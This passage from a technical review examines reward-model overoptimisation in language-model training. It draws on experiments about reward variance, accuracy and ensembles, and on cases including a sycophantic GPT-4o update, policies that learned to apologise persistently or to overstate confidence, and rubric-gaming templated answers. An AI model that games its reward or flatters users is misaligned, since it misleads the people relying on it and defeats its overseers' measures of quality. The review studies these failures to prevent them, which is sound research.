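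Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest average true reward that each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, whereas a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 per cent. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the results support slower-than-linear growth more clearly than they support either formula.

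The same curve explained 98.9 per cent of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2 per cent for the largest. These percentages measure only how well the curve fits, and the paper doesn't compare the gains of the three sizes directly. The paper adds good evidence about data, but not about whether larger reward models are safer.

Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. They used best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights the sampled answers by their scores. Both methods can only produce answers that the reference policy would write within 8,192 attempts. Policy gradient can reach far rarer answers, where smooth errors matter most.

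### Reward variance and the speed of training

A reward model that ranks answers correctly may still be a poor training target. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how much the proxy reward varies across the policy's answers to one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers. If all the likely answers score about the same, every advantage is close to zero, and so is the policy gradient.

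Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. The reward can be the proxy reward, the true reward or any other. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a language model following exact gradients in very small steps,

$$t_\gamma=\Omega\left(\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}\right).$$

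The symbol $\Omega$ means that the time is at least proportional to the expression in brackets. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small, as well as the initial gradient. Otherwise, the gradient might grow quickly and the bound might not hold.

High variance doesn't guarantee fast training, however, because variance measures how much scores differ, not whether the differences form a trend. With the wide policy in the one-dimensional model, the rapid error had a higher variance than the gradual one but hardly moved the policy.

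Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while a very inaccurate one can make it fast. Their inaccurate example gives a high score to one good answer and low, nearly equal scores to all the others. It ranks almost every pair of answers in the wrong order, but most of these errors are harmless because the policy only has to find the good answer. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer.

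To test the theory, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and trained five reward models for it. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the labels and the true reward. The five models differed in how many of their training prompts had comparisons between the policy's own answers, while the other prompts had answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which keeps every pair of answers to the same prompt in the right order.

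| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

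The variances are comparable because Razin and colleagues rescaled every reward model to have a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. A variance of 0.630 therefore means about 63 per cent of the total variance is between answers to the same prompt. The other 37 per cent is between prompts, and policy gradient can't use it. The rescaling also means the experiment did not test confidence in the sense of larger scores overall.

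The researchers trained the policy with RLOO and a KL penalty. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the rise in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28 with the rise in true reward, partly because the policy improved so slowly when trained on the perfectly accurate reward model with shrunk rewards. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

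The correlation of 0.83 with true reward is weaker evidence than it appears. With only six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so this one barely passes. The shrunk reward model also has far lower variance than the others, which probably accounts for much of the correlation. In four further experiments, which changed the policy, its fine-tuning data, the source of the true reward or the rescaling, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.41. The correlation with proxy reward was stronger, at 0.66 to 0.94.

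An average of variance and accuracy usually predicted the rise in true reward better than variance alone, with a correlation of 0.94 in the main experiment and between 0.29 and 0.89 in the others. This makes sense if variance determines how fast the policy moves and accuracy determines whether it moves in a good direction. Razin and colleagues also report that reward models tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, when they ranked UltraFeedback answers well but the policy's own answers badly. When the policy was trained for longer against a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner than when the policy was trained on the true reward itself, and sometimes fell.

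### RM-Gemma-2B

The effect of a wide spread without matching accuracy is clearest in RM-Gemma-2B, one of four public reward models that Razin and colleagues compared. It had the highest reward variance for all six policies in their RLOO experiments and produced the largest rise in proxy reward every time, but never the largest rise in true reward. The table compares it with whichever of the other three raised the true reward most. "Tuned" means the researchers fine-tuned the model on UltraFeedback, and "Instruct" models are public chat versions.

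| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B: proxy gain | True gain | Best alternative | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, tuned | 0.474 | 0.108 | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-2.8B, tuned | 0.583 | 0.094 | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.288 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 0.898 | 0.274 | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.743 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 0.870 | 0.243 | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.418 | 0.272 |
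| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.339 | 0.101 | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.232 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.255 | 0.094 | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.223 | 0.099 |

For Pythia-2.8B, RM-Gemma-2B produced twice the proxy gain of GRM-Llama-3.2-3B but little more than half the true gain. All rewards are on a common scale, so differences in units do not explain the large proxy gains. The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced RLOO with GRPO on three of the policies. With Pythia-1B, RM-Gemma-2B again had the largest proxy gain, 0.477, but its true gain was only 0.080, compared with 0.131 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B.

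On Pythia-1B, RM-Gemma-2B and RM-Tulu-V2-8B had almost the same variance (0.549 and 0.544) and nearly the same proxy gain, but the true gain was 0.108 with RM-Gemma-2B and 0.173 with RM-Tulu-V2-8B. High variance alone therefore does not explain the lower true gain. The two models differed more in accuracy, with RM-Gemma-2B correctly ordering 63.9 per cent of pairs of the policy's own answers and RM-Tulu-V2-8B 70.5 per cent. Across all six policies, RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four reward models.

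RM-Gemma-2B therefore shows how a reward model can move a policy quickly in a partly wrong direction. It did not cause overoptimisation, because the true reward still rose in every case. Training lasted only two epochs, and Shang and colleagues also found that this reward model improved all four of their policies. The results do not show whether the extra proxy reward came from one gradual trend or from many unrelated errors.

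### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, that high reward-model accuracy harms policy training. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. The reward models were built from Longformer, a network for long documents, and scored relevance, factuality or completeness. The researchers varied accuracy by stopping reward-model training at different points. For relevance, it ranged from 49 per cent after two steps to 69 per cent after up to 2,852. They report that a moderately accurate reward model produced the best policy on all three tasks and for all three policy sizes.

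A serious weakness of Chen and colleagues' experiments is the accuracy of the judges, the separate reward models used to score the trained policies. They were correct only 69.6 per cent of the time on relevance, 77.8 per cent on factuality and 70.9 per cent on completeness. The most accurate reward models used for training reached 69, 77 and 70 per cent, so the judges were hardly better than the models they were used to evaluate and could easily score the wrong policy higher.

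The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers picked the best policy from many combinations of reward model and training time. Each task has only one most accurate reward model but many moderately accurate ones, so the best of many noisy results would probably come from a moderately accurate model even if accuracy made no difference. The listed settings include a single random seed.

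Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting, but they did not test this on other kinds of questions. Differences in spread don't provide a consistent explanation either. The best reward model gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

The study may not provide even indirect evidence that confidence is harmful, although longer training often makes a reward model more confident as well as more accurate. The settings list fixed rewards of plus or minus 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality. If the reward models only chose between a positive and a negative reward, their confidence could not affect the size of the reward on those two tasks. The study provides no evidence about capacity because, as the researchers acknowledge, all the reward models had the same architecture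 and size.

### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that accuracy generally helps but is an unreliable guide. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each, and optimised a policy against each one. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave them 90 pairs to compare.

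For each pair of proxy and true reward models, the researchers calculated what share of the possible gain in true reward the proxy delivered. If training directly on the true reward raised it by 2 points and training on the proxy raised it by 1.5, the share was 0.75. The correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. A correlation of 0.64 means accuracy accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the share. This estimate is uncertain because the 90 pairs come from only ten reward models and are not independent. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality.

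The choice of test answers also mattered. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by true reward and calculated the proxy's accuracy on different parts of the ranking. The best predictor for PPO was how well the proxy could tell top answers from middling ones, while for best-of-n it was how well it could tell middling answers from poor ones. The researchers attribute this to PPO changing the policy more, so that more of its later answers rank near the top. A reward model can therefore have high average accuracy because it recognises bad answers, but be unreliable on the answers that PPO eventually produces.

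Testing a reward model on the policy's own answers was less useful than Razin and colleagues' results suggest. For PPO, it raised the rank correlation between accuracy and outcome only from 0.61 to 0.65, and for best-of-n the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64. The answers came from the policy before training, so the test doesn't measure how well the reward model ranks the policy's later answers.

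Accuracy on one type of prompt also predicted PPO's results on that type poorly. For mathematics, the rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.61 for best-of-n but only 0.15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO training. If so, a reward model's errors on chat questions could change the policy's answers to mathematics questions. Best-of-n avoids this because it chooses an answer to each prompt separately.

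Reversing labels changes a reward model's confidence as well as its accuracy, because contradictory labels keep the best-fitting score gaps small. The reversals are also random, so they resemble lucky labels more than a trend that continues past the data. A test on familiar answers can miss smooth errors, so these could weaken the link between accuracy and outcome further.

### Separating smoothness from the rest

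In each of these studies, the reward models differed in several ways at once.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What else could change | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Number of parameters and comparisons | Accuracy, smoothness | PPO, best-of-n |
| Aouad and colleagues | Number of comparisons and parameters, label noise | Accuracy, confidence, smoothness | Best-of-n, reweighting |
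| Razin and colleagues | Source of training pairs, spread of scores, choice of public reward model | Accuracy, smoothness | RLOO, GRPO |
| Chen and colleagues | Number of training steps | Accuracy, confidence, smoothness | PPO |
| Wen and colleagues | Share of reversed labels | Accuracy, confidence | Best-of-n, PPO |

None of these experiments varied smoothness alone. The shrunk version of ArmoRM comes closest to changing a single property, since it reduces the spread of scores while keeping their order. But the scores it shrinks are correct, so it can show only that a small spread slows learning, not whether a gradual error misleads a policy more than an abrupt one.

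A direct test could start from a gold reward model and add errors of the same average size in two ways. In one version, the error would rise steadily with a feature such as length. In the other, each answer would get a fixed random error, unrelated to the errors on similar answers. Researchers would adjust both versions to have the same reward variance and the same ranking accuracy on the policy's initial answers, then train identical policies against them. If the theory is right, the random errors should mainly slow training, while the steadily rising errors should lead the policy towards a false optimum. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with language models.

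## Failures in trained language models

Direct search can find gibberish that a reward model scores highly, but most of the failures developers have recorded in trained policies involve readable text. A reward model can score such text too highly for two reasons. Annotators may have liked similar answers, so that the bias was already in the labels, or the reward model may have applied a pattern to answers unlike any the annotators saw. Showing the new answers to the same annotators helps to distinguish these causes, because if they reject answers that the reward model scores highly, the score does not reflect their taste. Both causes can also operate together, as they did with answer length.

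### Summaries that annotators rejected

Stiennon and colleagues documented an early case in 2020, when they trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They kept only posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on comparisons. The method worked well with moderate optimisation. Annotators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

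To find out how far they could optimise against the reward model, the team trained several policies against an earlier version of it, using KL penalties of different strengths. Annotators compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, annotators preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward model scores corresponded to worse summaries.

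One heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the model it started from. Its summaries had at most 48 tokens, so the divergence averaged at least 5.2 per token, as if training had made each token it wrote about 180 times as probable. The summaries were long and badly written, with many odd phrases, though they still gave the gist of the post.

This is fairly clear evidence of extrapolation. The people who rejected the summaries were the same kind of annotators as those who supplied the labels, so a shared taste for such text cannot explain the high scores. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the reward model had limited capacity and had seen few comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries. Random scores would have been unrelated to quality, whereas a trend that continued past the point where it helped would produce the inverse relation they found. However, the team compared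 averages across separately trained policies, which do not show whether the error grew gradually from one summary to the next.

The team's later reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, was biased towards longer summaries. When annotators made small edits to improve summaries, the model preferred the edited version 82.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as other people did (84.1 per cent). When the improvement made a summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for people. A reward model can overrate length even when it is sensitive to small differences in meaning. This one preferred the original summary 97.2 per cent of the time over a version with the people's roles swapped.

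This length bias did limited damage at the level of optimisation the team finally chose. Adjusting for length lowered the policy's preference rate against human summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the larger policy's summaries were still preferred about 65 per cent of the time.

### Answers that claim certainty

Reward models can also favour a feature that hardly ever appears in their training data. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models prefer answers that state high confidence. They added a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer in nearly 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, and included a prompt explaining the scale. They then had reward models score two copies of the same answer, one with a random confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with one between 0 and 3.

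An open reward model based on Llama 3 scored the confident copy higher for 2,908 of the better answers and the hesitant copy higher for 76. For the worse answers, where low confidence would usually be more appropriate, it also scored the confident copy higher, by 2,785 to 177. In a harder test, the researchers put low confidence on the better answer of each pair and high confidence on the worse one. The table gives the results as percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

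| Reward model | Ranks original pairs correctly | Ranks pairs correctly with confidence reversed | Prefers high confidence on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 41% | 87% |
| Llama 3 reward model | 83% | 48% | 94% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 64% | 59% |
| Llama 3 reward model after correction | 82% | 69% | 38% |

Adding a line with a confidence score to the end of answers reduced the accuracy of two good reward models to chance or below. One of them, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward in the experiments of Razin and colleagues and of Shang and colleagues. This probably didn't affect their results, because ordinary answers don't end with a confidence score, but it shows that a gold reward model can have serious errors. Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy that was trained directly on comparisons and can also score answers, was less accurate on the original pairs but much less biased.

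Leng and colleagues note that reward-model training data generally contain neither requests for a confidence score nor answers that give one. The reward models must therefore have scored the added line by extrapolating from something else they had learned. Annotators may have preferred answers with a confident tone, which would make the labels part of the cause. Alternatively, the reward models may have treated a high number after an answer as a good rating. Asking for a doubt score, where 10 means very unsure, would help distinguish these explanations.

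The tests compared only low scores with high ones, so they do not show whether the reward rises steadily from 0 to 10. If it does, the trend is short because the scale ends at 10. A policy can reach the false optimum by changing only the score in its answers.

### What the bias does to a policy

To see how this bias affects training, Leng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B twice with PPO, using the same reward model. One run used ordinary prompts, while in the other a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. They then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

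If a policy is overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Otherwise, that sum is an upper limit on its average confidence. The next table applies this to three tests in which the policy reasoned before it answered.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | PPO, ordinary prompts | PPO, confidence prompts | Confidence prompts, corrected reward model |
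|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 86% | 88% | 96% | 87% |
| Professional knowledge | 89% | 89% | 98% | 88% |
| CommonsenseQA | 90% | 91% | 98% | 89% |

Accuracy on these tests changed by no more than about 4 percentage points from the starting model, so the policy trained with confidence prompts became much more confident without becoming much more accurate. On grade-school mathematics without written reasoning, it was right 10.5 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 89.5 per cent. These figures add up to 100 per cent, as they would if every answer were given with full confidence. Confidence was already about 98 per cent before reinforcement learning.

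After standard PPO, the calibration error of Llama-3-8B rose in 9 of 12 comparisons with confidence prompts but fell in 9 of 12 with ordinary prompts, partly because accuracy often improved. The paper's summary, that standard PPO makes calibration worse, is therefore too broad for this model. The difference fits how policy gradient works, since the reward model's preference for stated confidence can directly affect only answers that state it. The bias can so remain harmless until someone adds prompts that elicit such answers.

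The last column gives the best evidence that the reward model caused the overconfidence. The researchers fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones, then repeated the policy training with the same confidence prompts. The policy's stated confidence returned to roughly its original level. The fine-tuning hardly changed the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, so a test of ranking accuracy would have shown little difference between the reward model that produced an overconfident policy and the one that did not.

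Results for Mistral-7B were much weaker. With confidence prompts, its calibration error rose in six comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in one. Its training used five times the KL penalty and a fifth of the learning rate, so the policy may have changed less. It also had a different reward model, so it is impossible to say which difference mattered.

### The policy that kept apologising

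*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently because this raised its reward, and the reinforcement learning run collapsed.

The reward model could have learned this preference for apologies from correct labels. When a user asks for something harmful, a polite refusal that begins with an apology may deserve to win the comparison. A reward model that learns to value the apology on those prompts could then give the same bonus to a response that apologises for a good recipe. Annotators might instead have liked apologies in general, in which case the labels themselves were biased. The case study does not show which explanation is correct.

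Unlike length, an apology is either present in an answer or absent, so the policy doesn't need to follow a gradual trend to reach it. Because chat models already apologise now and then, the policy can produce high-scoring answers from the beginning. The bonus matters because it applies to many different prompts, so its effects add up instead of cancelling out.

Huang and colleagues also manually sorted a policy's answers to 100 prompts into those that exploited the reward model and those that did not, then compared the policy's internal representations of them. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. In the theory of Shang and colleagues, making one answer more probable also raises the probability of answers with similar features. Making one exploiting answer more probable could therefore make others more probable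 too, although nobody tested this directly.

As a remedy, the researchers feed the policy's internal representations into the reward model and retrain its small output layers as the policy changes. This raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B, trained with RLOO, from 30.2 to 38.2 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chat answers. It is less clear whether the method would have stopped the apologies, because the retraining uses no new human labels and treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. If the answer with an apology scores highest, this part of the update will strengthen the mistake.

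One result from the same experiments suggests that confidence can sometimes help. Part of the retraining deliberately widens the score gaps between answers to the same prompt, and removing that part lowered the win rate from 38.2 to 36.2 per cent. With retraining, the policy also moved further from its starting point than under ordinary RLOO, yet still gave better answers according to the automated judge. Wider gaps seem to help when the reward model mostly ranks the policy's current answers correctly, because they give training a clearer signal.

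### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known failure in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

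OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. It initially judged that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

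Changing the weights on reward signals can make training favour flattery even if the signals themselves stay the same. In an invented example, the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and user ratings score it 0.8 points above. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the flattering answer's combined score is 0.64 points lower. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, its combined score is 0.08 points higher, and training then makes flattery more probable. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or scores.

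OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

This account suggests that the labels were the more likely of the two sources of error. Users did give higher ratings to some agreeable answers, and the trial repeated the bias because it also relied on what people liked at the time. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still have rewarded flattery. OpenAI's explanation does not establish that the model reached an unseen region, or whether any reward signal was smooth or overconfident. The episode is good evidence that changing the balance of rewards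 can alter a model's behaviour in ways that ordinary tests miss, but only weak evidence about the shape of reward-model errors.

### Overoptimisation without a learned reward model

Policies can also overoptimise a target that wasn't learned from comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with ROUGE, which scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one. When they optimised ROUGE with best-of-n sampling, the quality of the selected summaries peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

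A more recent example comes from rubric-based training, in which a language model marks each answer against a list of written criteria. If $s_k$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B this way, using GRPO on medical questions with about 30 criteria each. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, marked the answers during training. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the policy's answers to 1,000 difficult health questions with criteria written by physicians. The researchers treated the stronger model's mark as the gold score.

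The gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240, even though its proxy score was higher. The gold score fell further on science questions, dropping about 22 points from its peak.

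Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit. Such text satisfies generic criteria like "well-organized" but adds little content. Almost all the marking errors were false acceptances. At step 600, 43.4 per cent of all science criteria were accepted by GPT-4o mini but rejected by the gold judge, and the reverse happened for 0.1 per cent.

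Bias in either judge could make one curve fall while the other rose only if the bias was not fixed. It might depend on style, for example, if the stronger judge were too harsh on templates. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that nearly all their results come from single training runs. The change in the answers themselves makes a real decline more likely.

Smoothness is therefore not necessary for overoptimisation. There was no scalar reward model here, and each verdict was either 0 or 1. The reward could not exceed 1 either, and GRPO removed its overall scale, so unlimited score gaps played no part. The policy may still have had a fairly gradual path to higher reward. With 30 criteria of equal weight, meeting one more adds about 3 percentage points, and the same generic criteria recur across many prompts. A habit such as opening with a tidy list can therefore raise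 the score slightly on almost every prompt. Averaged over thousands of answers, many small jumps could give the policy as steady a direction as a smooth score would. The researchers did not measure the shape of the reward along that path.

### Why changing the criteria helped

Rubric dropout, the remedy that gives the paper its name, randomly leaves out a share of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they stay comparable. The next table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late gold score and the late gap between the judges are averages over steps 400 to 600.

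| Training | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Late gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points |
| Medical, reweighted towards criteria that separate answers | 31.0% | 27.0% | 40.2 points |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

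Dropout barely changed the peak in the medical runs and mainly reduced the decline afterwards. Even with dropout, the science score fell by 16.4 points from its peak.

The mathematics suggests how it might work. Let $f$ be the probability of dropping each criterion, and $\delta_k$ the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the average verdict for its group. Before GRPO rescales it, the answer's advantage shrinks on average by a factor of $1-f$, which the rescaling largely cancels. Its variance across random choices of criteria is

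$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion is independently dropped with probability one half, both lead by 5 points on average. The first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, so its standard deviation is 5, compared with about 1.6 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion vary much more than the reward for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and do not claim to have shown that it is the cause.

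If dropout only added noise, it might just slow the policy's progress towards the same false optimum. To check, the researchers compared policies at points where GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted the same share of criteria. When that share was 40 per cent on the medical questions, the gold score was 28.5 per cent with all criteria and 31.3 per cent with half of them dropped. When it was 35 per cent on the science questions, the scores were 50.8 and 52.5 per cent. Dropout seems to have led to somewhat higher gold scores at the same rate of wrong acceptance, although differences this small could change with another run.

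Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward the same list of headings and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a whole raised the late gold score by a further 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science questions at the same nominal drop rate.

Reweighting had the opposite effect, with the late gold score falling below that of ordinary training. It gave more influence to the criteria on which a policy's answers differed most, which should strengthen the training signal. But those may be the criteria the policy is learning to exploit, which could explain the lower score. Razin and colleagues found that a wider spread of rewards speeds up training, and in this run the extra signal may have gone to the exploited criteria.

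## Ways to lower or flatten false optima

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, leaving out criteria at random reduced the decline but did not stop it. Other remedies lower doubtful scores, restrict the policy, or collect new labels. Each is based on an assumption about where reward models go wrong, so its successes and failures are also evidence about what causes overoptimisation.

### Penalising disagreement between reward models

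If an unfamiliar answer gets a high score only by an accident of training, other reward models trained on the same comparisons will probably score it lower. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models with different random seeds and combined their scores in two cautious ways:

$$r_{\text{worst}}(x,y)=\min_i r_i(x,y),\qquad r_{\text{var}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

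Here $r_i$ is the score from reward model $i$, $k$ is the number of models, $\bar r$ is their average score and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose one answer scores 1 from four models and 6 from a fifth, while another scores 1.5 from all five. The first answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. But its lowest score is 1, and with $\lambda=0.5$ its variance of 4 gives a penalised score of $2 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0$. The second answer scores 1.5 under both cautious rules, so both rank it higher.

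The experiment used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold reward model with 7 billion, and proxy reward models with 44 million. In one version, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation. Final gold reward was about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75 per cent higher when they were noisy. Simple averaging led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

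Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. Coste and colleagues therefore show that errors peculiar to one reward model cause much of the overoptimisation, at least when the reward models are small. PPO can move a policy much further than best-of-n can, which may be why it still exploited errors that all five models shared.

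Taking the lowest score works only if the reward models have the same zero level. That level is arbitrary, so one model might score every answer to a prompt ten points below the others, and its score would then always be the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* therefore adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps the models' scores centred near zero.

They also made their reward models more diverse. They pretrained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each. In a best-of-n test on summaries, those chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3 per cent, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90 per cent. Separate pretraining also gave better results in reinforcement learning, but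 the policies still found ways to exploit the ensemble.

### Why reward models can agree and still be wrong

One of those exploits was answering in lists. About 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data were lists, so annotators had shown no clear preference for them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. On the summarisation task, the policy's summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. A policy trained for factual consistency instead came to write short summaries that left out numbers. In each case, training against a single reward model had much the same effect as training against the ensemble.

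This can happen in the length example. Suppose five separate groups of annotators each compare 4,700 pairs of answers of up to 300 words and, as before, choose the longer of two answers 100 words apart 62 per cent of the time. A straight-line model fitted to one group's choices again has a slope of 0.49 points per hundred words, with a standard error of 0.03. If the five models give a 300-word answer the same score, they score a 2,000-word answer 8.3 points higher on average, with a standard deviation between models of only 0.5.

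With $\lambda=0.5$, the variance penalty reduces that lead by only 0.13 points, and the penalised score keeps rising until answers reach about 55,000 words. With ten times as many comparisons, the slopes would be closer together and the penalty even smaller, but the models would be just as wrong about the 2,000-word answer.

Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble measures how much their scores depend on arbitrary training choices, such as the annotators or the random seed. An error that comes from extending a real trend doesn't depend on those choices, so the models are likely to share it. Ensembles are therefore better at detecting jagged errors, which tend to differ between models, than smooth errors, which mislead the policy more strongly. *Helping or Herding?* similarly argues that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data because all their members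 extrapolate in the same way.

Banerjee and colleagues use disagreement to adjust the KL penalty instead of the score. They multiply each answer's term in the penalty by $\sigma^2(y)$, the variance of its score across reward models. For one prompt, the best policy then satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{\bar r(y)-\mu}{\beta\,\sigma^2(y)}-1,$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The larger the variance, the less the score affects the answer's probability. The solution printed in the paper omits $\mu$, which would make uncertain answers more attractive than certain ones whenever their scores were equal and negative.

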